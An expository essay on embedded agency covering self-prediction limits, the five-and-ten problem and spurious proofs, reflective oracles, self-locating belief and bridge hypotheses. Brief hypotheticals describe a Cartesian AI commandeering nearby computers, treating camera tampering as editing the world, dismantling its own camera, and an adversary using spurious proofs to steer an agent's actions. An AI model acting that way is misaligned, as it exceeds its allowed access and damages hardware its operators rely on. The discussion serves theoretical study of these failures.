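In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) traces limits on self-inspection to paradoxes of self-reference and to theorems about *fixed points*, which are inputs that an operation leaves unchanged. Kleene's theorem is one of those that make such paradoxes possible in computing.

No forecasting program can always tell from a program's text whether that program will print "yes" or "no". By Kleene's theorem, for any forecaster we can write a program that gets its own text, runs the forecaster on it and prints the opposite of the forecast. The forecaster must either be wrong about this program or never finish its calculation. Improving the forecaster doesn't help, because we can write another such program for the new version.

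This trick works only if the program can read the forecast. Three lamps respond differently to a forecast of "on" or "off":

| The lamp's response to the forecast | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|
| It comes on regardless | "on" |
| It does what the forecaster predicted | "on" and "off" |
| It does the opposite | neither |

An observer who keeps her own forecast private can predict the contrary lamp perfectly if she knows which forecast it will receive. With the obedient lamp, either forecast would come true, so knowing its wiring doesn't tell the forecaster which one to give. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the contrary case with a map of an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and make sure it is wrong.

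Kolchinsky's co-author Wolpert had earlier proved limits of this kind for physical devices in general. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, considers all the histories of the universe that its laws allow. An *inference device* has a setup X and a yes-or-no conclusion Y, both of which depend on the history. It *infers* a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, there is a setup x such that

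in every possible history with X = x, Y is "yes" exactly when Γ = γ.

For example, suppose the linkage between the left switch and the peg has a lever with two settings. A raised peg means "yes" to the question "Is the left switch up?" when the lever is set to "copy", and "yes" to "Is the left switch down?" when it is set to "reverse". The peg and lever together therefore infer the position of the switch.

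However, they can't infer the position of the peg. That would require a setup in which a raised peg correctly answers "Is the peg down?", so the peg would have to be up exactly when it was down. Every device has this problem with its own conclusion, so no device can infer every yes-or-no fact.

Two devices can't infer each other either, if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose Ann and Bob could infer each other's conclusions. Ann would then have a setup that guarantees her conclusion is the same as Bob's, and Bob would have one that guarantees his is the opposite of Ann's. If both chose these setups, their conclusions would have to be both the same and different. So in any group of such devices, at most one can infer all the others.

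In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows the position of every particle and all the forces, and so can predict the entire future. Wolpert thinks Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". Suppose a universe has deterministic and reversible laws, and contains a computer that will display "yes" or "no" at noon. The states of the universe in which it displays "yes" lead to a certain set of states an hour later. We ask the computer whether the universe will be outside that set at one o'clock. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside. The computer is wrong either way, even if its programmer gave it the correct answer in advance.

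These results hold with or without chaos, quantum mechanics or limits on computing power, but they depend on a strict definition of inference, under which a device must be guaranteed to answer each question about the quantity correctly. A weather service that is right 99 days in 100 doesn't meet this standard, although Wolpert also extends the theory to probabilistic devices. Some facts that a device can't infer may also be of no interest to anyone. Wolpert acknowledges that his limits often don't matter in practice, and he proves that for any quantity there is some device that could infer it. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) develops his comparison with computing, noting that a device may reach no conclusion for some setups, just as a program may run forever on some inputs.

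### The five-and-ten problem

An embedded agent must make choices despite these limits. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an exact model of its environment would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. This is a problem for standard Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent starts with a complete set of possible worlds and rules some out as it learns. The agent might still store the true laws of physics and the starting conditions compactly, much as a quine stores its text, but it could work out only a few of their consequences.

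What an agent does know about itself can also interfere with its choices. Suppose it can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any result B given that action A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0/0,

which is undefined. An agent that compares its actions by their conditional probabilities then has nothing to compare.

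Demski and Garrabrant's main example uses proofs instead of probabilities. The agent is a program that knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whichever amount the agent takes, $5 or $10. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y in the time available, and otherwise takes the $10.

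It seems that this agent must take the $10. But consider the statement P: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." In formal logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. We can therefore reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof, and the agent has time to find it.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
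3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is also true.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

The agent has both programs, so it can prove step 5 itself. Now it needs only a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a sufficiently powerful formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

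□(□P → P) → □P.

So P is provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. P is true, but only because the agent acts on the proof.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. This may seem like cheating, because there is no other evidence for P. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true", which exists by a construction like Kleene's. If L is provable, the system can prove both L and that L is provable, and so can prove P. The system can itself prove that if L is provable, P is provable. By assumption, it can also prove "if P is provable, then P is true", so it can prove "if L is provable, then P is true". This is equivalent to L, so the system can prove L, and therefore P.

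The same reasoning causes trouble for standard theories of knowledge. On the possible-worlds definition, a component can know only what is true, and for any P, it knows "if I know P, then P is true". If we replace "provable" with "known" in Löb's argument, it follows that the component knows every P, including that 0 = 1. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way once they include self-referring sentences like L, and it proposes two logics that avoid the problem. The rock's perfect introspection caused no contradiction earlier because the usual logics don't include self-referring sentences.

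### Keeping an agent uncertain about itself

The agent may avoid the spurious proof if it searches through short proofs first and accepts the first one it finds about what both actions lead to. In this simple world, the shortest such proof isn't spurious, so the agent takes the $10. But Demski and Garrabrant note that spurious proofs don't get much longer when the world gets harder to predict. If we replace the world with a complicated program that pays the same amounts, the spurious proof may be the shortest.

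It is also not enough for the agent to be slightly unsure what it will do. Suppose a robot is confident that it always takes the left path, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be disastrous, because it imagines doing so with damaged circuits. If it always goes left for this reason, it never finds out what the right path is like.

The robot could learn more by occasionally choosing at random, as long as it can't predict when it will do so. But an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a woman applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her intentions. If she stole on a random impulse, she might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it. If she concludes from this that stealing is worthwhile and makes it her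 policy, the interviewer will see her intention and not hire her.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) warns that an adversary could use spurious proofs to make an agent take any action. The remedy it describes is an agent willing to defy a proof about what it will do. For instance, before comparing the bills, the agent could look for a proof that it won't take the $10, and take the $10 if it finds one. Finding such a proof would therefore make its conclusion false, so the agent will never find one if its proof system proves only truths.

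This is a useful application of the contrary lamp. An agent built this way can have its complete program and still be unable to prove beforehand which bill it will leave behind. Giving up this information about itself lets it treat both actions as open. No amount of information about itself could interfere with a rock in this way, because nothing a rock does depends on comparing alternatives.

### Reflective oracles and logical induction

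If two agents each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation ends. *Reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this by using chance. An *oracle* is an imaginary aid that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. Usually, an oracle for ordinary programs can't answer questions about programs that consult it. Answering those questions takes a more powerful oracle, which has the same limit, and so on.

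A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Will this program print 1 with a probability greater than p?" The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Now suppose that a contrary program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will print 1 with probability greater than ½, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let q be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so the program prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were less than ½, the program would print 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer "yes" and q would be 1. If q were greater than ½, the oracle would always have to answer "no" and q would be 0. Only q = ½ is consistent, because the program then prints 1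 with probability exactly ½ and the oracle may answer at random.

Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem of an agent modeling a world that contains it to rock-paper-scissors, in which a player who can foresee the other's move always wins. Two players can predict each other without contradiction only if each picks every move with a probability of one third. With a reflective oracle, agents can reason about themselves and one another as they would about any other part of the world. But these agents need unlimited computing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs, so the approach doesn't show how a small agent could reason about a big world.

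Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction* in 2016 for reasoners that haven't worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. It works like a market in bets on mathematical statements, with each price serving as a probability. The market adjusts its prices so that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

In logical induction, a self-referring sentence such as "the market's price for this sentence today is below 50 cents" ends up with a price very close to 50 cents. If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders could profit by buying, and if it were clearly higher, they could profit by selling. Logical induction therefore lets a limited reasoner have sensible beliefs about its own beliefs, but it doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. A reasoner that is nearly certain it will take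 the $5 can still have absurd beliefs about what would happen if it took the $10.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that predicts its own actions along with its observations. The agent builds on Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment. The 2025 paper replaces the environments with "universes" that contain the agent, which learns about itself by the same method as it learns about everything else.

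What it learns about itself can then be evidence about other agents. Suppose an agent plays a single round of a game with a copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Let r be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent, whatever that choice is. The agent's expected scores are

cooperate: 3r

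defect: r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r.

Cooperating is better if r is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. An exact copy in the same situation has an r close to 1, so the agent cooperates. This way of choosing is *evidential decision theory*, which treats an action as evidence about the rest of the world. Supporters of *causal decision theory* recommend defecting instead, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's and the agent scores more by defecting whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is rational for embedded agents, but this is still controversial in decision theory.

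AIXI's preference for simplicity favours universes with similar agents, because two copies of one program have a shorter description than two unrelated programs, so Meulemans and colleagues don't have to build in the belief that other agents are similar. They prove that this preference always produces positive mutual information between the agent's way of acting and its environment.

The agent's predictions converge on the truth if the universes it considers include the actual one, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to meet because the actual universe contains the agent and other agents that are predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues meet it by giving the agents a reflective oracle. The agents can then predict one another consistently, and eventually each acts nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs about itself and the rest of the universe.

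An agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can still be mistaken, since its observations never test them. The robot that always goes left could keep believing that the right-hand path is dangerous. The agents also have an oracle and a list of every computable universe, so they aren't smaller than their world in the way embedded agents are. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical parallel in AI systems built on foundation models, which learn to predict actions and observations together. But such systems have limited memory and no oracle, so the proof that predictions converge doesn't apply to them directly.

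## How a description from outside can yield an agent's own point of view

An agent could have an accurate description of its whole world and still not know where in that world it is, which would make the description hard to act on. In 2021, Demski and Flint disagreed about whether a theory of knowledge has to deal with this problem from the start.

### What third-person descriptions are for

Demski defines a third-person description as a hypothesis about the world that we can root at any location to recover the view from there. For example, if we pick a room and a direction on a museum's floor plan, we can work out what a visitor standing there would see. Demski offers this definition as a solution to the mind-body problem (how subjective experience fits into an objective world) because it makes the link between the two part of what "objective" means.

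He thinks people invented such descriptions to communicate. The word "car" covers the front, the side and every other view of a car, so people standing in different places can all use it. Someone who says "to my left" instead of "left" lets her listeners convert the direction into their own. Similarly, a listener who wants the window shut can accept "I want the window open", but not "the window should be open". He therefore wants a description to specify what counts as a viewpoint, and he counts any physical object as one.

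Flint agrees that third-person descriptions are justified on practical grounds. But physicists describe gravity and entropy without mentioning anyone's point of view, so he suggests that an account of knowledge might start the same way. He doesn't object to first-person perspectives, but he isn't sure the account needs them.

Flint's suggestion suits his investigator. She isn't trying to communicate with anything in the sealed container, and she can look for correlations between one region and the rest of the container without imagining what it is like to be that region.

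Demski's case is stronger when someone inside the world has to use the description. Newton's law of gravity gives the weight of a hammer on the Earth and on the Moon. But an astronaut who wakes up in a closed capsule and doesn't know whether she has landed on the Earth or the Moon can't use the law to predict what the hammer will weigh on her scales. Entropy is a worse example for Flint than gravity, because its value depends on what an observer leaves out of her description.

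### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker each time he went round the counter, and he eventually realized that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that this shopper was making a mess. He stopped following the trail because he acquired a new belief, which he would have expressed as "I am making a mess."

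Perry argues that no description of him can replace the word "I" in this explanation. If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had seen himself in a mirror and taken the reflection for someone else, he would have believed that the man he saw was making a mess. That belief would have been about himself, but he would have pushed his cart faster to catch the man. Two lost campers can likewise agree about every sentence in their guidebook and disagree about which lake they are standing beside. They disagree about *self-locating information*, which is information about which thing in the world one is, or where and when one is.

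Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know which possible world they live in, and therefore every fact that a third-person description of it could contain. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are looking from. If one of them found out which god he was, he would gain knowledge without learning any new fact about the world.

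Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it does. Everyone in a world has that property or no one does. But only one of the gods has the property of living on the tallest mountain, so he cannot learn that he has it from a description of the world as a whole. On this account, ordinary beliefs about the world are a special case of beliefs about oneself.

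### One bit missing from a complete map

We can measure what the gods lack. Suppose a warehouse has a north room and a south room, with an identical robot in each. One room has a red light and the other a green one. The exit is on the left in one room and on the right in the other. There are therefore four equally likely layouts, W. Each robot also thinks it equally likely that its own location, L, is the north room or the south room. Its total uncertainty is

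H(W,L) = 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

Both robots now receive a map that shows the lights, the exits and a robot in each room. This removes the two bits about the layout but leaves

H(L|W) = 1 bit.

Adding detail to the map wouldn't help, because both robots would receive the same detail. To use the map, a robot also has to see the colour of the light in its own room, S:

| What each robot has | Bits it still lacks | Average number of robots that get out |
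|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| The map | 1 | 1 |
| A view of its own light | 2 | 1 |
| The map and a view of its own light | 0 | 2 |

With only the map, the robots run the same program on the same data, so they both turn the same way and just one of them finds the exit. The light alone doesn't help either, since a robot without the map doesn't know which room is red. This is the one-time pad again, with the map as the key:

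I(S;L) = 0, but I(S;L|W) = 1 bit.

The map already shows that the north room's light is red. The camera adds that the light *here* is red.

Lewis explains another of Perry's examples in the same way. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library. He may eventually conclude from the books that exactly one person in the world is seeing what he now sees, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five on floor six. He can then work out who and where he is, but only because he can see the shelves around him as well as read the books.

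### Whether the missing bit explains anything

*Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* recounts how the philosophers Cappelen and Dever set out in a 2013 book to show that this entire topic is "an illusion", then defends Perry against them. Sceptics about self-locating belief generally treat the shopper's puzzle as one case of a wider one. For example, someone who wants to meet Mark Twain may walk past Samuel Clemens but will behave differently once he learns that they are the same man, and the word "I" plays no part in this.

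The comparison works less well for the robots. A reference book could have told Twain's admirer what he needed to know, but the robots' map already contains everything a reference book could contain.

A better sceptical argument is that an investigator can explain everything the robots do without any first-person facts. Red light strikes a camera in the north room, the camera sets a memory cell to 1, and the program then turns the robot towards the exit. She can even measure the missing bit. If she swaps the robots between rooms many times, each robot's memory cell varies with the room it is in, and the cell and the room have one bit of mutual information. If the robots stay where they are, she can pick one at random and treat which robot she picked as a variable.

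Perry's own solution helps the sceptic. He distinguishes what people believe from the *belief state* in which they believe it. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which leads each of them to check their own cart, although each believes that a different shopper is making a mess. A professor who believes all along that her meeting starts at noon will pass through the states "it will start", "it is starting" and "it has started", which lead her to prepare, to go and to apologise. An outside observer can sort people by these states and predict what they will do. Perry therefore sees no need for private facts that only one person can grasp. He still thinks the word "I" does something that no other term can, and *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (Perry, 2022) maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he originally meant.

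The sceptic is right about explanation, so Flint can start where he wants to. But the robot can't use the investigator's explanation to find the exit. Even after reading a complete account of how red light makes the northern robot turn, it would still have to look at its own light. To put the missing bit into her account, the investigator also had to include the robots' locations as a variable, which is much of what Demski wanted from a third-person description.

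Suppose we replace the robots with two identical rocks. On the correlation view, whether the rocks lack this bit depends on what has happened to them. If one of the lights has bleached the rock beside it, anyone with the map can tell from a rock's colour which room it is in. If the rocks still look exactly alike, their colour doesn't show this. But on Lewis's account, someone who lacks the bit fails to ascribe to herself a property that she has, and a rock ascribes no properties to anything. On Perry's, the bit matters because it affects what someone does with her other beliefs, and a rock has no beliefs.

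The question arises once a system has a description of a world that includes several places the system could be. It is therefore better to say that the question doesn't arise for a rock. It doesn't arise for a thermostat either, since a thermostat can respond to the temperature of its own room without a map that shows other rooms.

### An agent outside the world it models

AIXI also avoids the question, because its designers settled the answer in advance. It receives a sequence of observations, outputs a sequence of actions and looks for programs that predict the observations. These programs are its models of the world, and none of them includes AIXI itself. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger calls such reasoners "Cartesian" because they assume a strict boundary between themselves and their environments. He describes the problem of building a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its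 hypotheses as parts of the physical world.

In the comments on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), one person imagines a Cartesian AI that notices some computing power nearby, reprograms it for its own purposes and destroys itself, because it was running on that computer. Bensinger adds that such an agent might see tampering with its camera as a godlike power to edit the world rather than as a way of changing its own observations.

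The commenter V_V doubts that the distinction is fundamental. If including itself in its model improves an agent's predictions, a smart enough agent will learn to do so, just as people start out as intuitive dualists and later learn that drugs and injuries affect the mind. AIXI can't model itself exactly, because it is uncomputable and considers only computable worlds, but V_V thinks computable versions easily could. Another commenter argues that AIXI would at least find the machine it runs on, because one program that predicts its observations simulates the physical universe and then reads off the input to a particular laptop.

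The program in this reply consists of a model of the physical world and a rule for deriving the agent's observations from that model. An embedded agent needs some version of that rule. Even Meulemans and colleagues' version of AIXI, which predicts its own actions, takes a sequence of actions and observations as given.

### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger calls an agent's belief about how its experiences relate to physical states a *bridge hypothesis*. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, he imagines an agent called Cai that sees four colours at a time and tries to predict the next four. With C for cyan, Y for yellow and M for magenta, it has seen

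CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY.

Cai believes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, and that the other tiles are white, black or grey and change by fixed rules. It takes the four colours to be its neighbours to the south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
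| Physics | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and black tiles between white ones turn white, with an exception to each rule | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |
| Next four colours | CYCM | CMCM |

The last row comes from running each set of rules forward one step. Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge and hypothesis B the simpler physics, so an agent that prefers simple explanations must decide how to weigh the two. If Cai allows bridges of any complexity, it can conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complicated experience. Putnam used the same freedom to interpret a rock as running programs. If Cai insists on very simple bridges, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own sensations.

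Agents also need bridges to their own hardware. An AI that examined its transistors under a microscope would find that each has either a positive or a negative voltage, but it would still have to learn which voltage it experiences as a 1. If it could sense how much memory it was using, that would also be evidence about the world, since the world must contain a computer with at least that much memory. Its programmers could specify the bridges in advance, but they aren't certain of the physics, and the hardware may change.

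The approach assumes a stream of data in the agent's own format and a way to compare the complexity of physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger considers the objections that building in a permanent division between these two kinds of hypothesis is risky, that the bridges might fail when the agent expands onto new hardware, and that the division seems suspiciously dualistic for a purely physical agent. A footnote credits Alex Flint with a similar worry, seven years before his sequence on knowledge.

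Bensinger answers that perceptions and hypotheses do different jobs even if both are physical. Cai would see colours but expect nothing if it had no hypotheses, and its beliefs would never change if it had no perceptions. If it had both but no bridge between them, it would collect data and then discard them. The only possible exception he knows of is *updateless decision theory*, which does not update hypotheses at all.

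This is a good argument for having bridges, but it assumes we can already tell which processes are the agent's perceptions. A commenter on the earlier post imagined an AI made of gears and pulleys, and suspected that the line between its internal information processing and the rest of the world is part of our model of the machine.

### Asking which computations the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, object to bridge rules mainly because of their complexity. They expect a bridge rule to be more complicated than the laws of physics, and complicated hypotheses can take a very long time to learn. For example, an agent that needs to guess a password of n binary digits may have to try about 2ⁿ passwords. A Cartesian agent also starts out believing it is about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, because the two bridge rules are about equally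 hard to specify.

Such an agent may also mistake a simple change in its observations for a major event. If someone throws a towel over its camera, every pixel goes black. This is easy to describe in terms of pixels, so the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black is only slightly more complicated than the hypothesis that they stay the same. And because a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, it can't count the fact that the theory of evolution explains how it came to exist as evidence for the theory.

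Kosoy and Appel therefore start from outside, by asking which computations the universe runs. If the universe runs the agent's program on a certain history of observations, then the agent has that history. The agent doesn't have to learn a separate bridge from physics to its camera.

To answer the question, they consider both the physical state φ and the *computational universe* y, which specifies the output of every program. An agent can be uncertain about y as well as φ, because it can't run every program. If we leave out probabilities, a hypothesis Θ is a set of pairs (y, φ) that could be actual. The *bridge transform* adds a set α, which contains y and any other computational universes that the physical facts don't rule out. It allows the combination (y, α, φ) if

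(y′, φ) is in Θ for every y′ in α.

We can think of this as changing the output of a program while holding the physical facts fixed. If the hypothesis doesn't permit this, the universe must be running the program. Suppose that a program prints 0 or 1, and that a certain lamp is on:

| Hypothesis | Outputs that the physical facts can leave open | Is the universe running the program? |
|---|---|---|
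| The lamp is on exactly when the program prints 1 | Only 1 | Yes |
| The lamp has nothing to do with the program | 0 and 1 | Not necessarily |
| The lamp has nothing to do with the program, but the agent already knows that it prints 1 | Only 1 | Yes |

The last answer is clearly unwanted. Kosoy gives the example of asking whether the universe is running "2 + 2". The theory always answers yes. The question makes sense only for programs whose results the agent doesn't know, and ordinary probabilities don't represent this ignorance well enough. If an agent assigns definite probabilities to the outputs, the bridge transform implies that almost every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use *infra-Bayesianism*, in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions without weighing them against each other, and prepares for the worst of them. The agent must also be ignorant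 in this way about its own future actions, which helps it avoid difficulties like the five-and-ten problem.

Before the robots in the warehouse see their lights, both run the same program on the same data. According to the theory, the universe is then running one computation in two places, and there is no further fact about which robot that computation is. When the robots look up, the universe runs the program on both "red" and "green", and the agent needs a good response to each. Kosoy similarly says that if an agent sees a red room, it matters that it sees one but not where it is. So under this theory, there is no missing bit to supply. This is attractive if one accepts that a program's viewpoint is the computation and not the machine that runs it, which many people would dispute.

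The theory assumes that the agent knows its own source code, has access to a computer, and cares about which computations happen and what their results are, not about physical states as such. The question "Which physical thing am I?" becomes "Where does my program run?", but the agent has to be told which program is its own.

Kosoy considers the strongest objection to be the *monotonicity principle*. In the original theory, an agent must never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. Suppose that an agent cares only about its own experiences, and that the only two it can have are seeing a red room and seeing a green room. If L is how bad an outcome is, then

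L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both), and L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

For this agent, death is always the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse, whatever happens to the copy. A commenter pointed out that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy replied that she didn't know how the theory could represent people as agents, and later wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

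*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove this requirement. It still treats something's existence as depending on whether the universe runs a particular computation anywhere, in any way. Someone who doubts that the robots share a viewpoint until their observations differ has the same reason to doubt the newer version.

### Where the boundary and the observations come from

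Bensinger starts with an agent's observations, and Kosoy and Appel start with its program. An account of knowledge that started with physics alone would have to explain where the observations and the program come from. If one of the warehouse robots gets its pictures by radio from a camera on the ceiling, is the camera part of the robot?

On the correlation view, an analyst can put the camera on either side of the boundary between agent and environment, as Fagin and colleagues do with a message buffer. Anything that happens to the robot and depends on its surroundings can count as an observation, including the slight warming of its case when the light is on. The view therefore gives an embedded agent many observations but no reason to regard any particular set as its own.

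Fewer things count as observations on the usability view. The pictures count because the robot's program can read them and use them to choose a direction, but the warmth of the case doesn't count unless some program measures it. The boundary goes around the processes that read the observations. As with the recording kart, it is unclear whether programs that never run should be included.

On the function view, an investigator who follows Kolchinsky and Wolpert would try the boundary with and without the camera and see which system depends more on its information to survive. On Demski's later theory, the pictures are about the room wherever she draws the boundary, and the same is true of the thermostat's contact.

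On the observer view, the boundary and the observations are both part of a model that someone has chosen. An embedded agent can't rely on an outsider to choose one, so it has to model itself, and its bridge hypothesis amounts to an interpretation map for its own hardware. Leaving the camera out of a model of a robot only makes an outside observer's model worse, but the same mistake might lead the robot to take its camera apart for components.
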